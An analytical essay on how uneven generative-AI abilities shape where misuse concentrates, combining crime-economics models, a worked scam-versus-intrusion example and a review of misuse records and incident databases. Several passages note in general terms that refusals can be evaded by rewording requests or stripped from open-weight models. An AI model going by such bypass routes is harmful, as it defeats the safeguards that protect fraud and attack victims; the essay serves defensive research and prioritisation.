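# How the uneven abilities of generative AI shape where misuse concentrates

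## What a capability gap is and why it might steer misuse

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Developers train them by having the program adjust itself to an enormous collection of examples until its output resembles them. A model that can draft a contract can also draft a fraudulent one, and people have used generative models for scams, fake pornography, political deception and attacks on computer systems, though for some of these far more than others. The models' abilities are also uneven. Researchers call them "jagged" because a model may manage a hard task and then fail at one that looks simpler. How far the uneven abilities explain the uneven misuse is an open question. It matters to defenders because, if misuse follows ability, seeing which ability is coming next would give them some warning of the next kind of abuse.

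### The basic terms

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines misuse as the deliberate use of generative tools in ways that may cause harm, which excludes accidents and malfunctions. For example, a man misuses an image model if he generates photographs of a flat that does not exist so that he can advertise it and pocket the deposits. If a landlord's chatbot puts the wrong floor area into an honest advertisement, the mistake is a model error rather than misuse.

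A capability gap is the difference between what a harmful task requires and what an available model can reliably do. A fraudster advertising an invented flat, for example, needs pictures that show the same rooms from several angles. If the model moves the window from one picture to the next, there is a gap, which a later model closes if it keeps the room consistent. How reliable the model must be depends on the task. The fraudster can discard twenty bad pictures and keep one good one, but he can't discard bad sentences in a live telephone call. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, adds that harm often depends on a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with. The fraudster also needs a bank account to receive the deposits, and better pictures don't help him open one. If most such frauds fail at that step,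 it is the bottleneck, meaning that its low success rate limits how often the whole fraud succeeds.

Ease is how little skill, time, money and risk it takes to get a usable result. A phone app that draws the flat from one typed sentence is easier than a program the man must first install on a powerful computer, even if both produce the same pictures. Demand is how many people want a harmful outcome and how much it is worth to them. Plenty of people would take a stranger's deposit, for example, but hardly anyone wants a forged bus ticket from last year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures both ease and demand in time. It compares the hours a novice would need to cause some harm with the hours novices are willing to spend on it. A formal model of the attacker's choice can extend this comparison.

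Uplift is the improvement a model gives over the best method the same person has without it. A fraudster who could simply copy photographs from a genuine listing gains little from generated ones. If he writes poor English and wants to correspond with English-speaking tenants, a chatbot may help him a great deal. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure this as a ratio,

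U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of the same kind of people without it),

where the people without AI still have search engines and other ordinary tools. If they complete 4 tasks in 20 unaided and 12 in 20 with a model, U is 3. If they complete none unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning flag, since the model has made possible something that was out of reach. The ratio hides the absolute level, though: a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5, and the second would probably worry a bank more.

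The choice of baseline also matters. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that evaluators usually compare a model with web search but may also compare it with models already on the market. The paper warns against relying on the second comparison alone, because each release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

A safeguard is any measure that stops or discourages harmful use. A common example is a chatbot refusing to write a letter that pretends to be from a bank. Monitoring, account bans and restricted access are also safeguards.

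### Why a model's abilities are uneven

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans describes models as highly competent in some areas and error-prone in neighboring ones, so a model may answer one question correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, with the same confidence. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a large weakness in visual problems, such as counting the separate shapes in a picture. The best of six leading models solved 9 of the 85 problems (about 11%), while people averaged about 96%.

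A model's abilities are uneven partly because its training data covers some things far more than others. Language is the clearest example. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A model's scam letters would probably also be more convincing in English than in Amharic.

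The type of output matters too. A picture with one odd shadow may still fool a hurried viewer, whereas a program with one wrong character may not run. Physical movement is harder still. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a Stanford AI Index finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, while scores on software tasks were rising sharply.

Whether a model can complete a task also depends on how many steps must succeed in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n of them with probability pⁿ. A twenty-step task succeeds about 36% of the time at 95% per step, and about 82% of the time at 99%. A gain of four percentage points per step, which a user might barely notice in conversation, therefore more than doubles the success rate of the whole task. Real systems don't follow this formula exactly, because they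 sometimes correct a mistake and sometimes let one mistake cause the next. Still, the pattern is consistent with Anthropic's results. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the longer and more complex the task, the larger the new model's lead over Anthropic's older ones. A long criminal task can therefore stay out of reach for years and then become feasible fairly quickly.

These tendencies do not predict which particular task a model will fail. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) calls the pattern easy to observe and hard to explain, because in a large system researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires or whether the system computes them.

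### Two explanations of where misuse concentrates

One explanation is that people use a model for whatever it makes easy, so harmful uses concentrate around its strengths. Felson and Clarke (1998) made a similar argument about crime in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, where they argued that easy or tempting opportunities draw people into it. A shop that makes stealing easy produces more thieves and makes each one more efficient. In their account of the rise in burglary in the 1960s and 1970s, the best predictor of the annual rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) applies the psychologist James Gibson's theory of affordances to generative AI. The theory holds that an object's design suggests how people can use it. On this view, a tool that offers to write in anyone's style suggests impersonation as a use.

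The rival explanation starts with what attackers want. People sought money, revenge and influence long before generative AI, and they will use whichever tool works. Ronald Clarke recalls that his critics in criminology took a similar view of crime in general. They thought that opportunity determined when and where an offence took place, but that its causes lay in the offender. NIST is less absolute, but it also holds that the risk depends partly on attackers' motives and resources, and that their existing tools may suit them better than a model.

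If misuse depends mainly on what models make easy, a complete list of one month's misuse should follow a ranking of tasks by how easily and reliably models do them. Petty harms would be common wherever they were simple to commit, and lucrative crimes that models do badly would hardly appear. If demand matters more, the list should resemble crime before generative AI, with profitable frauds near the top. Attackers would use models for those frauds even where the models perform poorly, and correct the errors by hand.

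The two rankings often agree. Models write scam messages easily and many people want them, so a flood of scam messages doesn't help us choose between the explanations. More useful evidence comes from abilities that models have but few people want to abuse, and from outcomes that many people want but models cannot yet deliver. Even Felson and Clarke leave room for demand, observing that thieves take the latest hit album more often than a Beethoven recording that is about the same price and just as easy to carry.

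The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict when a model gains an ability. If ease explains where misuse concentrates, the matching kind of misuse should rise soon afterwards, some of those responsible should be newcomers, and total harm should grow. If demand explains it, misuse should rise only where many people already wanted the outcome and lacked an easier way to get it. Otherwise, either the ability should go unused, or established offenders should adopt it in place of an older method, which would increase the number of AI-assisted crimes but not the number of victims.

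Neither motive nor ease seems to explain misuse on its own. Greed does not jump in the month of a product release, so a surge in misuse that month must be explained partly by the new ability. Ease alone, however, does not explain why an ability would go unused for years. Both may matter if a capability gap holds back demand that already exists. The size of that demand would then determine how much misuse follows, and the closing of the gap would determine when.

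Blocking an ability also tests whether opportunity causes crime. If it does, misuse should fall. If it doesn't, the result should be displacement, meaning that misuse moves to another tool, target or method. Clarke describes how England required steering locks only in new cars and thieves turned to older ones, while Germany required them in all cars and theft fell at once and stayed down. A safeguard that only one AI company adopts looks more like the English rule, since other models remain available. Clarke also cites a review of 102 prevention studies, 68 of which found no displacement, which is evidence against assuming that attackers always move on. But those studies mostly concern physical places and goods, and switching chatbots takes less effort than finding another car to steal.

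### Inability, refusal and lack of access

Some kind of misuse may be missing from the record because models cannot do it, because they can but refuse, or because the people who would attempt it have no access to a model that would comply. Anthropic's releases in 2026 show why the difference matters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026), the company unveiled Claude Mythos in April but kept it from the public because it could become a powerful tool for hackers. In June it released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to everybody, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same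 division, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less guarded version. A would-be hacker faces safeguards on Fable and has no access to Mythos, and neither obstacle is a capability gap in the model.

The three barriers, inability, refusal and restricted access, come from different measures and fail for different reasons. NIST's list of mitigations includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data to try to keep the model from gaining the ability, training the model to decline harmful requests, and limiting risky features to trusted users. Inability ends when a better model arrives or when someone supplies the missing skill by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Refusal is more fragile. NIST notes that models will often comply if an adversary rewords the request, and a user can remove the refusals from an open-weight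 model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Restricted access fails when credentials leak or when a competitor releases an equally capable model to the public.

*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in text-based tests of three kinds of fraud, safeguards rather than general capability determined how much help a model gave. The few seriously useful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Somebody who plotted fraud assistance against model ability would have found no trend and might have wrongly concluded that ability was irrelevant, when refusals were masking its effect. Inability is also hard to prove because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, performance depends heavily on the examples and wording a tester chooses.

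### Which defences to build first

Defenders have to set priorities, and fear has been a poor guide. Marchal and colleagues found mostly unsophisticated misuse in early press reports, despite wide concern about advanced state-run operations. If misuse concentrates where AI makes it easy, the best early investment is in the model itself. Developers would test each new ability for harmful uses before release and add safeguards. They could expect to prevent a good deal of harm this way, because many of the people they deterred would not look for another method. If misuse follows demand, the same money does more when spent protecting targets, through bank checks, software repairs and procedures for confirming a caller's identity, which work whatever tool the attacker uses. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found that criminals had adopted AI mainly within existing low-profit schemes,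 which gives some support to protecting targets, at least for cybercrime.

A rental scam that advertises an invented flat could be countered by blocking the image model from generating the pictures, or by having the letting site hold every deposit until the tenant has the keys. Holding deposits also works against fraudsters who copy photographs from real advertisements. But it does nothing to stop someone using the same image model to make fake nudes of a classmate. There is no payment to hold in that case, so a safeguard on the model may be the only barrier before the harm occurs.

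## How ease, demand and cost combine in an attacker's choice

Holding a tenant's deposit and blocking the image model would both discourage a rental fraudster by lowering what he can expect to make. Economists have analysed crime as a choice of this kind since the 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Differences in costs and benefits can therefore explain why some people offend and others don't, even if they all want the same things. The same reasoning applies to the narrower question of whether somebody who wants a harmful outcome will use a generative model to get it.

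### When AI is worth using

Suppose that success is worth V dollars to a person. His best method without AI succeeds with probability p₀ and takes labour that he values at c₀, so on average it brings him Vp₀ − c₀. With AI the probability is p₁ and the labour is c₁. AI also brings burdens that the old method didn't have. He must learn the tool and perhaps find a way around its refusals, and the company that runs it may keep a record of what he typed. Let r stand for this added effort and expected penalty. He comes out ahead with AI if Vp₁ − c₁ − r is larger than Vp₀ − c₀, which rearranges to

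V × Δp + Δc > r,

where Δp is the rise in the chance of success (p₁ − p₀) and Δc is the labour saved (c₀ − c₁).

Demand enters through V, the model's abilities mainly through Δp, and ease through Δc and r. Δp measures uplift as a difference instead of a ratio because the attacker's income depends on the difference. If V is $500, raising p from 1% to 5% is worth $20 to the attacker and raising it from 10% to 50% is worth $200, although both are fivefold increases.

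Saved labour can be reason enough to use AI. If a chatbot's letters persuade no more tenants than the fraudster's own, Δp is zero, but he will probably still use it if it spares him an evening's typing. He may even accept slightly worse letters. With V at $500, a fall of two percentage points in his success rate loses him $10 on average, which is little to give up for a free evening. Misuse can therefore be common in a task where the model is no better than the people it replaces, and a test that measured only success rates would not show why.

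People differ in all these quantities. A skilled forger gains little from an image model, while a beginner may gain a lot. The total misuse of one kind is

M = D × S,

where D is the number of people who want the outcome and S is the share of them for whom the condition holds. Becker also arrives at the total number of offences by adding up individuals who differ in wealth, education, upbringing and much else. Since D and S multiply, a better model produces no misuse if nobody wants the outcome, and strong demand produces none if AI is worth using for nobody.

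In routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), a theft or an assault needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone who could prevent it, all in one place at one time. Crime can therefore rise without any increase in the number of motivated offenders, if everyday life leaves more property unguarded. A generative model may have the same effect when it makes new targets suitable. For example, a fraudster who could once write only to tenants who shared his language can now write to many who don't.

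Attackers who switch to AI from an older method raise M without adding victims, unless better odds of success or saved time let them reach more people. For newcomers, AI-assisted crime has to be more attractive than whatever else they would do with their time, which is the comparison Becker originally made.

### A scam and an intrusion

Suppose a man can use AI for either a scam or an intrusion into a company's computers. The scam is worth $500 if it succeeds. AI raises his chance of success from 10% to 20% and saves him $100 of labour, but he counts the added risk as a $50 cost.

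The intrusion is worth $50,000 to the attacker, who cannot attempt it without AI. With AI, he would complete four of its five steps 90% of the time each. The fifth, such as getting from an ordinary employee's account to an administrator's, would work 1% of the time. His chance of completing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.66%, and each attempt costs him $1,000 in effort and risk.

| Use of AI (illustrative) | V | Δp | V × Δp | Δc | r | Net gain |
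|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | $500 | 10 points | $50 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Intrusion, weak step at 1% | $50,000 | 0.66 points | $328 | $0 | $1,000 | −$672 |
| Intrusion, weak step at 50% | $50,000 | 33 points | about $16,400 | $0 | $1,000 | about $15,400 |

At first he uses AI for the scam and not for the intrusion. Then a new model completes the intrusion's weak step half the time. This raises the chance that the whole intrusion succeeds to about 33% and makes an attempt worth about $16,400, so he switches. He is no greedier than before and the $50,000 payoff has not changed, but someone who watched only his behaviour might conclude that he had become more ambitious.

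The attacker switches from the scam to the intrusion long before the model can do the weak step reliably. The intrusion breaks even when that step succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 3.4% it is more profitable than the scam. A tester who found that a model failed at the step 19 times in 20 might call the attack infeasible, although it would already be profitable.

The comparison also depends on how long each crime takes. If the scam takes an afternoon and the intrusion takes months, the man could run many scams in the time one intrusion takes. He would need about 154 scams to match one intrusion attempt with the weak step at 50%.

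The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk, since it counts a 0.66% chance of $50,000 as equal to $328 in cash. Becker notes a widespread belief that raising the chance of conviction deters offenders more than raising the punishment by the same percentage, and he cites two studies of American felonies that support the belief. He shows that if it is true, offenders like risk, at least within the range of punishments they face. An attacker who likes risk might attempt the intrusion at 1% odds, much as people buy lottery tickets. If attackers do like risk, we should expect more failed attempts at ambitious crimes than the averages imply.

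### Weak steps and strong steps

Criminologists call a sequence of steps like this a script. Cornish borrowed the idea from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994) to examine how a crime unfolds. A script may start well before the offence, for instance when the offender obtains a false identity document, and end well after it, when they sell the stolen goods. Cornish wanted to help people prevent crime, and each step is a point where someone might interrupt it or where a model might help the offender.

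If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the script is the product of the chances of completing each step:

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Doubling any one of these doubles P. But perfecting a step that works 90% of the time raises P by only a ninth, whereas a step that works 1% of the time could improve a hundredfold. In the illustration, perfecting all four strong steps would raise the value of an attempt from $328 to $500, half its cost. Improving the weak step from 1% to 2% instead would raise the value to $656.

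A benchmark that averaged over steps would hardly show an improvement in the weak step. The five steps of the intrusion have an average success rate of 72.2%. Doubling the weak step's success rate raises that average only to 72.4%, while perfecting the four strong steps raises it to 80.2%, even though the first change matters more to the attacker.

Improving a strong step becomes worthwhile once the weak step has improved. Perfecting a strong step adds about $36 to the value of an attempt when the weak step works 1% of the time, and about $1,800 when the weak step works half the time. The same modest improvement in a model may therefore be useless to attackers one year and quite useful the next.

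When a model is weak at one step of a crime, an attacker can sometimes get past that step without a better model. If each attempt takes little time or money and failures alert nobody, he can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, 69 independent attempts give him an even chance of succeeding at least once. He can also do the step himself or pay somebody who knows how. The model's weakest step limits the crime only where neither repeated attempts nor human help is practical.

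### Why attackers leave working methods alone

An attack can work and still not pay. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), tried to explain why most internet users came to no harm although many neglected basic precautions. Their answer was that somebody who attacks a crowd has to make a profit on average, and the failures may cost more than the successes bring in. Florêncio and Herley write the attacker's expected gain, in slightly simplified notation, as

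gain = (1 − s) × (a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + …) − C,

where a₁ is the chance that the first user succumbs, G₁ is what the attacker would take from that user, and so on through everyone he attacks. C is the cost of attacking them all, and s is the chance that a bank or another service stops the fraud anyway. If s is close to 1, better scam letters add almost nothing.

They apply this to people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and an attacker's software can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account in a million. If that account holds $100 and a hundred attackers use the same method, each can expect $1 for every million customers he tries.

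Competition of this sort probably matters for generative AI, since thousands of people can use the same model. As more attackers exploit a new ability, they divide the same victims among themselves. V then falls for each attacker, and a surge of misuse may fade even though the ability remains.

Attackers may also ignore a method that works because an easier one is available. Murdoch and colleagues published a technique that made a shop's card terminal behave as if the thief had typed the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw no need for thieves to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards that lacked the protection. Similarly, a rental fraudster who can copy photographs from a genuine listing has no need to generate them with AI.

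The cost of reaching each victim matters too. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which require work for each victim. Spam is scalable, while the intrusion in the illustration is targeted. Because a targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, he has to find victims worth much more than average. If a generative model can research a person and write a convincing personal letter for a few cents, people of ordinary means could become worth targeting.

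Attackers are also slow to replace a method that still works. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied how mass attackers choose among software vulnerabilities. An exploit, which is a program that uses a vulnerability to break in, is expensive to build but cheap to keep running, and its income declines as owners repair their machines. If a fraction θ of N machines has the vulnerability and owners repair them at rate λ, then Nθe^(−λt) machines are still open after time t. The attacker does best to keep the old exploit until it no longer earns enough, then pay for a new one. He waits longer if the new exploit is expensive, and switches sooner if it opens many machines that the old one can't.

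Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers. The data, which they collected in July 2013, contains about 2.3 million observations, each describing a pair of attacks on similar machines and the time between them. Attackers mostly reused exploits they already had. Even when two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. Attackers also preferred flaws that were simple to exploit, and they seldom attacked a second flaw in the same version of a program.

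Internet Explorer 7 looked like an exception, since attackers had used two flaws in that one version. But one exploit was the other with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so the second had taken almost no work to make. If a generative model made every new exploit that easy, attackers would lose their main reason to put off making new ones. Defenders have benefited from that delay. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, reports that the top 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of attacks across most types of software. If exploits were easier to make, attacks could spread to many more flaws. This could happen quickly, because mass attackers usually take exploits from a shared pool instead of writing their own, so a few skilled people with a good model could supply the other attackers.

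Allodi and colleagues' 2.3 million observations support the view that effort restrains attackers, but their regressions explained only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern, although the researchers doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets. The records are also more than a decade old and predate generative AI, so they describe attackers for whom a new exploit was expensive.

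### Telling ease from demand

Suppose investigators count 1,000 cases of some misuse in a month. There could be 10,000 people who want the outcome, with AI worth using for 10% of them, or 2,000 people who want it, with AI worth using for half. Investigators can't tell which from the total alone. But if a better model made AI worth using for everyone who wanted the outcome, misuse would rise tenfold in the first case and only double in the second.

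A change in ability is more informative, because misuse rises in proportion to S if D stays the same. But it is hard to know whether D stayed the same, because what people want may change over several years, and publicity about a new tool may attract people who had never considered the offence.

Comparing similar kinds of misuse can help separate the effect of a new AI ability from that of rising demand. If AI models can make convincing still images well before they can make convincing video, investigators can check whether fake videos increased faster than fake stills once the video models improved. A general rise in the wish to deceive people should affect both. Investigators can learn little from the comparison unless the numbers of fake videos and fake stills moved together before the video models improved.

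Defenders may also react to the same event. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), Ransbotham and Mitra studied what happened when software flaws were made public immediately. Attacks began to spread sooner and reached slightly more of the target systems, but their total volume fell slightly. Ransbotham and Mitra explain this as a race in which the announcement helped attackers but also pushed security companies to build countermeasures faster. A new AI ability could set off a similar race if banks or websites prepare for it. Investigators who looked only at the volume of attacks might then wrongly conclude that the ability had made no difference.

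A lack of change is generally harder to interpret than a rise because it has several possible explanations. Few people may want the outcome, another step may still block it, or the old method may be just as good. If attackers are as slow to change as Allodi and colleagues found, the investigators may also have looked too soon.

### Attackers who calculate differently

Florêncio and Herley model the attacker as a stranger who wants money, and explicitly exclude revenge, curiosity and the desire for fame. Many people who misuse generative models have motives like the excluded ones, and some hardly weigh their options at all.

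Status is the easiest of these motives to include. Becker counts an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", and Allodi and colleagues allow for attackers whose reward is admiration on hacker forums. But if V can stand for any satisfaction, an analyst can explain any act afterwards by assuming V was high. The formula is useful only with separate evidence of what people want, such as what they pay for or ask for on forums. When the reward is status, ease can also make an attack less attractive, because hackers may admire a break-in for its difficulty and respect it less if anybody could do it with a chatbot. For these attackers V falls as the model improves, so the condition still applies, but V and Δp no longer vary independently.

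Someone who attacks out of ideology may value success very highly and care little about prison. The labour saved and the expected penalty then hardly matter to him, so his decision depends almost entirely on Δp. He may also want one particular target and refuse any easier substitute, so his choices won't shift between crimes as the man's did in the illustration. The bottleneck arithmetic still applies to him, since his ideology doesn't help him complete a step he can't do, but he is more likely to spend years getting past it.

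Impulse has nearly the opposite effect. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate in a moment of spite is unlikely to weigh the chance of punishment. The effort he faces right then does restrain him, so a few minutes of inconvenience may prevent more harm than a long prison sentence. For people like him, the formula's penalty term has little effect, and ease matters more than it does for a professional.

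A tool can also make people want to use it. The criminologist Richard Wortley argued that situations may prompt or provoke an offence as well as make it possible, and Cornish and Clarke (2003) revised their classification of prevention techniques partly to meet his concerns. If an app that undresses people in photographs gives users an idea they would not otherwise have had, D rises with S. A comparison before and after the app's release would still measure the effect of making it available, but not how much of the demand already existed.

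People also know less about the tools than the formula implies. They act on the Δp they expect, which may come from an advertisement or a news story, so they can adopt a hyped tool before it works well or overlook a capable one. Becker denies that his approach requires perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, and for repeated crimes that seems reasonable. Florêncio and Herley observe that attackers repeat and copy an attack that makes money and abandon one that doesn't, so a fraudster who sends letters every day will soon find out whether a chatbot's letters bring in more deposits. Somebody planning a single attack can't learn this way, and may choose AI for a step it does badly.

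## What records of misuse count and what they miss

Researchers cannot easily check whether attackers really choose this way, because nobody has a complete list of what people have done with generative models. They combine evidence from news reports, user accounts that AI companies have banned, reports to hotlines, and complaints to the police. Each source captures some kinds of misuse far better than others.

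### The first broad count

Marchal and colleagues, who worked for Google, made the first broad count, using reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. A monitoring tool scanned millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites, and the researchers also searched by hand, pairing words such as "deepfake" or "Midjourney" with words such as "harass" or "victim". Removing duplicates and irrelevant reports left 191 cases. Two of the researchers independently read each report and noted the tactics in it, then settled disagreements by discussion. Where they could, they also recorded what the person responsible wanted, though they call this an educated guess.

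Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting a model's ordinary abilities. The rest were attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person. The table shows how often the researchers linked each tactic to each medium. A case could involve several tactics, each of which could use several media.

| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video | Total |
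|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 | 56 |
| Invented personas | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| Mass production and amplification | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 44 |
| Falsified evidence | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Altered likeness of a real person | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Copying of protected works | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
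| Targeting and personalisation | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Counterfeits | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 | 258 |

Audio and video account for 49 of the 56 links for impersonation, and text for only three. Fraudsters may use chatbots to write as somebody's boss more often than this count suggests. A cloned voice is recognisably the work of AI, but an email in the boss's name may look the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so a journalist would have no reason to mention AI.

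Of the 249 tactic counts in Marchal and colleagues' table, 26.5% fall under opinion manipulation, 20.5% under profit, 18.1% under fraud, 6.4% under harassment and 1.2% under cyberattacks. Marchal and colleagues describe these as shares of cases, but the counts come from only 191 cases. A propaganda campaign that used fake profiles, fake photographs and a cloned voice would count three times. The 66 counts under opinion manipulation could therefore come from as many as 66 cases (35% of the 191) or as few as 20 (10%). The minimum assumes that a case counts only once for each tactic, since 20 of the 66 counts are for impersonation.

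The 249 counts also include 37 from research demonstrations, in which people mostly broke AI systems to expose their weaknesses rather than to harm anyone. Without them, the share for opinion manipulation rises to 31%, profit to 24%, fraud to 21% and cyberattacks to 1.4%. Sexual imagery of adults and children makes up about 12% of the 249 but is hard to see in the list of goals. For example, paid services that "undress" women in photographs come under profit, which is one reason harassment looks so small.

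### Does most misuse need little skill?

Marchal and colleagues conclude that most misuse exploits easily accessible abilities and needs little technical expertise. Their data support the first claim well. Excluding research demonstrations, only 2 of 212 counts involve an attack on an AI system. One was a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures for models that copy them, and the other was an uncensored chatbot.

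The second half is less certain, because the researchers recorded which tactics were used, not how much skill they took, and an easy AI step can be part of a difficult crime. In one of their cases, fraudsters imitated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and persuaded the worker to transfer $25 million. Even if the video was easy to make, the fraudsters still had to find out who the colleagues were, set up the call and move the money. News reports may also leave out the hard part. If a fraudster spent a week getting around a chatbot's refusals, a journalist would probably see only the letters the chatbot wrote, and the case would look like ordinary use.

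The researchers offer two other explanations for why impersonation and similar tactics lead. First, photographs and recordings of people are plentiful online, so anybody can feed them to a model. This also makes misuse easier, but the ease depends on the supply of source material as well as on what the model can do. Second, fake people may attract more press coverage. The researchers also suspect that journalists miss covert uses, such as disguising malicious code to get it past filters.

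Demand could also explain the pattern, since few people may want to cause the rare harms. Fraud outnumbers cyberattacks by 15 to 1 in the tactic counts, but online crime in general is similarly lopsided. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists about 16 times as many complaints about investment fraud alone as about malware and ransomware (which locks a victim's files until they pay) combined. The ratio in the news reports might therefore have been much the same if the models of 2023 had been equally good at fraud and cyberattacks. Rarity alone is weak evidence of a capability gap, although complaints probably understate the harm from computer attacks, since one intrusion can affect thousands of people.

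The link between low skill and simple misuse has also weakened since 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers, including a hacktivist using stolen access keys, who each sustained campaigns against several victims. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators.

### News reports and incident databases

The best-known public databases of AI incidents also depend on news. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors combine those about the same event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's data come from a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models then pick out the events in which AI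 did harm.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the first database and 9,218 in the second. The counts differ partly because the OECD monitor may record one event as two if articles about it appear more than four days apart, and it sometimes counts an article about a general trend as an incident.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD's records, merged them with the AI Incident Database and a third collection, and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. The total includes malfunctions, such as Google's chatbot telling a student to die, so it is not a count of misuse. The researchers could match 1,901 of the incidents to the financial filings of companies that supplied or used the AI. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these, so without journalists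 most would probably have stayed unknown.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. The chances of getting through these six filters multiply, so if one kind of misuse is twice as likely as another to get through each, it is 64 times as likely to end up in the database. Modest differences in visibility can therefore make a ranking of misuse by recorded cases very misleading.

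News-based records over-count misuse that is dramatic, new, obviously the work of AI, and harmful to people who can make themselves heard, especially in English. A fake video of an American celebrity meets all these conditions. The same records under-count misuse such as scam messages that chatbots write in Amharic and intrusions that companies never disclose.

Records of misuse also count events rather than victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for deepfake investment scams and found 21 entries for 2025, which together had between 23 and 970,166 victims. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Because the database merges reports of the same event, a surge like that may count as one incident, just as a single phone call in a cloned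 voice would.

Records drawn from social media posts don't depend on journalists, but they have their own bias. *Move Fast and Mend Things* sorted 575,000 posts about AI harms, made over 18 months.

Of these, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) assigned 14,929 to deepfakes and similar abuse, 2,930 to AI-assisted malware and cyberattacks, and 94,005 to models' factual errors. People post about what they come across, and most come across wrong answers far more often than malware.

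### Banned accounts and hotline reports

AI companies can see misuse that never reaches the news, including failed attempts. Anthropic published a report on cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covering cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). But it warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report therefore gives much more space to spies and inventive hackers than a full list would, and less to routine fraud.

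A list of every banned account would be less selective, but it would still include only the accounts a company looked for and caught. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that a company's figures depend on how much it invests in detection and include harms it prevented. A rise in bans may therefore mean more misuse or better detection.

Each company also sees only its own products. Sexual imagery is not among Anthropic's seven areas, which is unsurprising because people use its models mainly for text and code. Nobody can ban a person who runs an open-weight model at home. A banned account may also not belong to the person who misused it. In one of Anthropic's cases, hackers worked for about three weeks through an AI access key stolen from a victim. Bans are also hard to match with news reports. Booth found that more than a third of the incidents in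 the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown developer, partly because reports of a scam on Facebook name Meta but not the tool used to make it.

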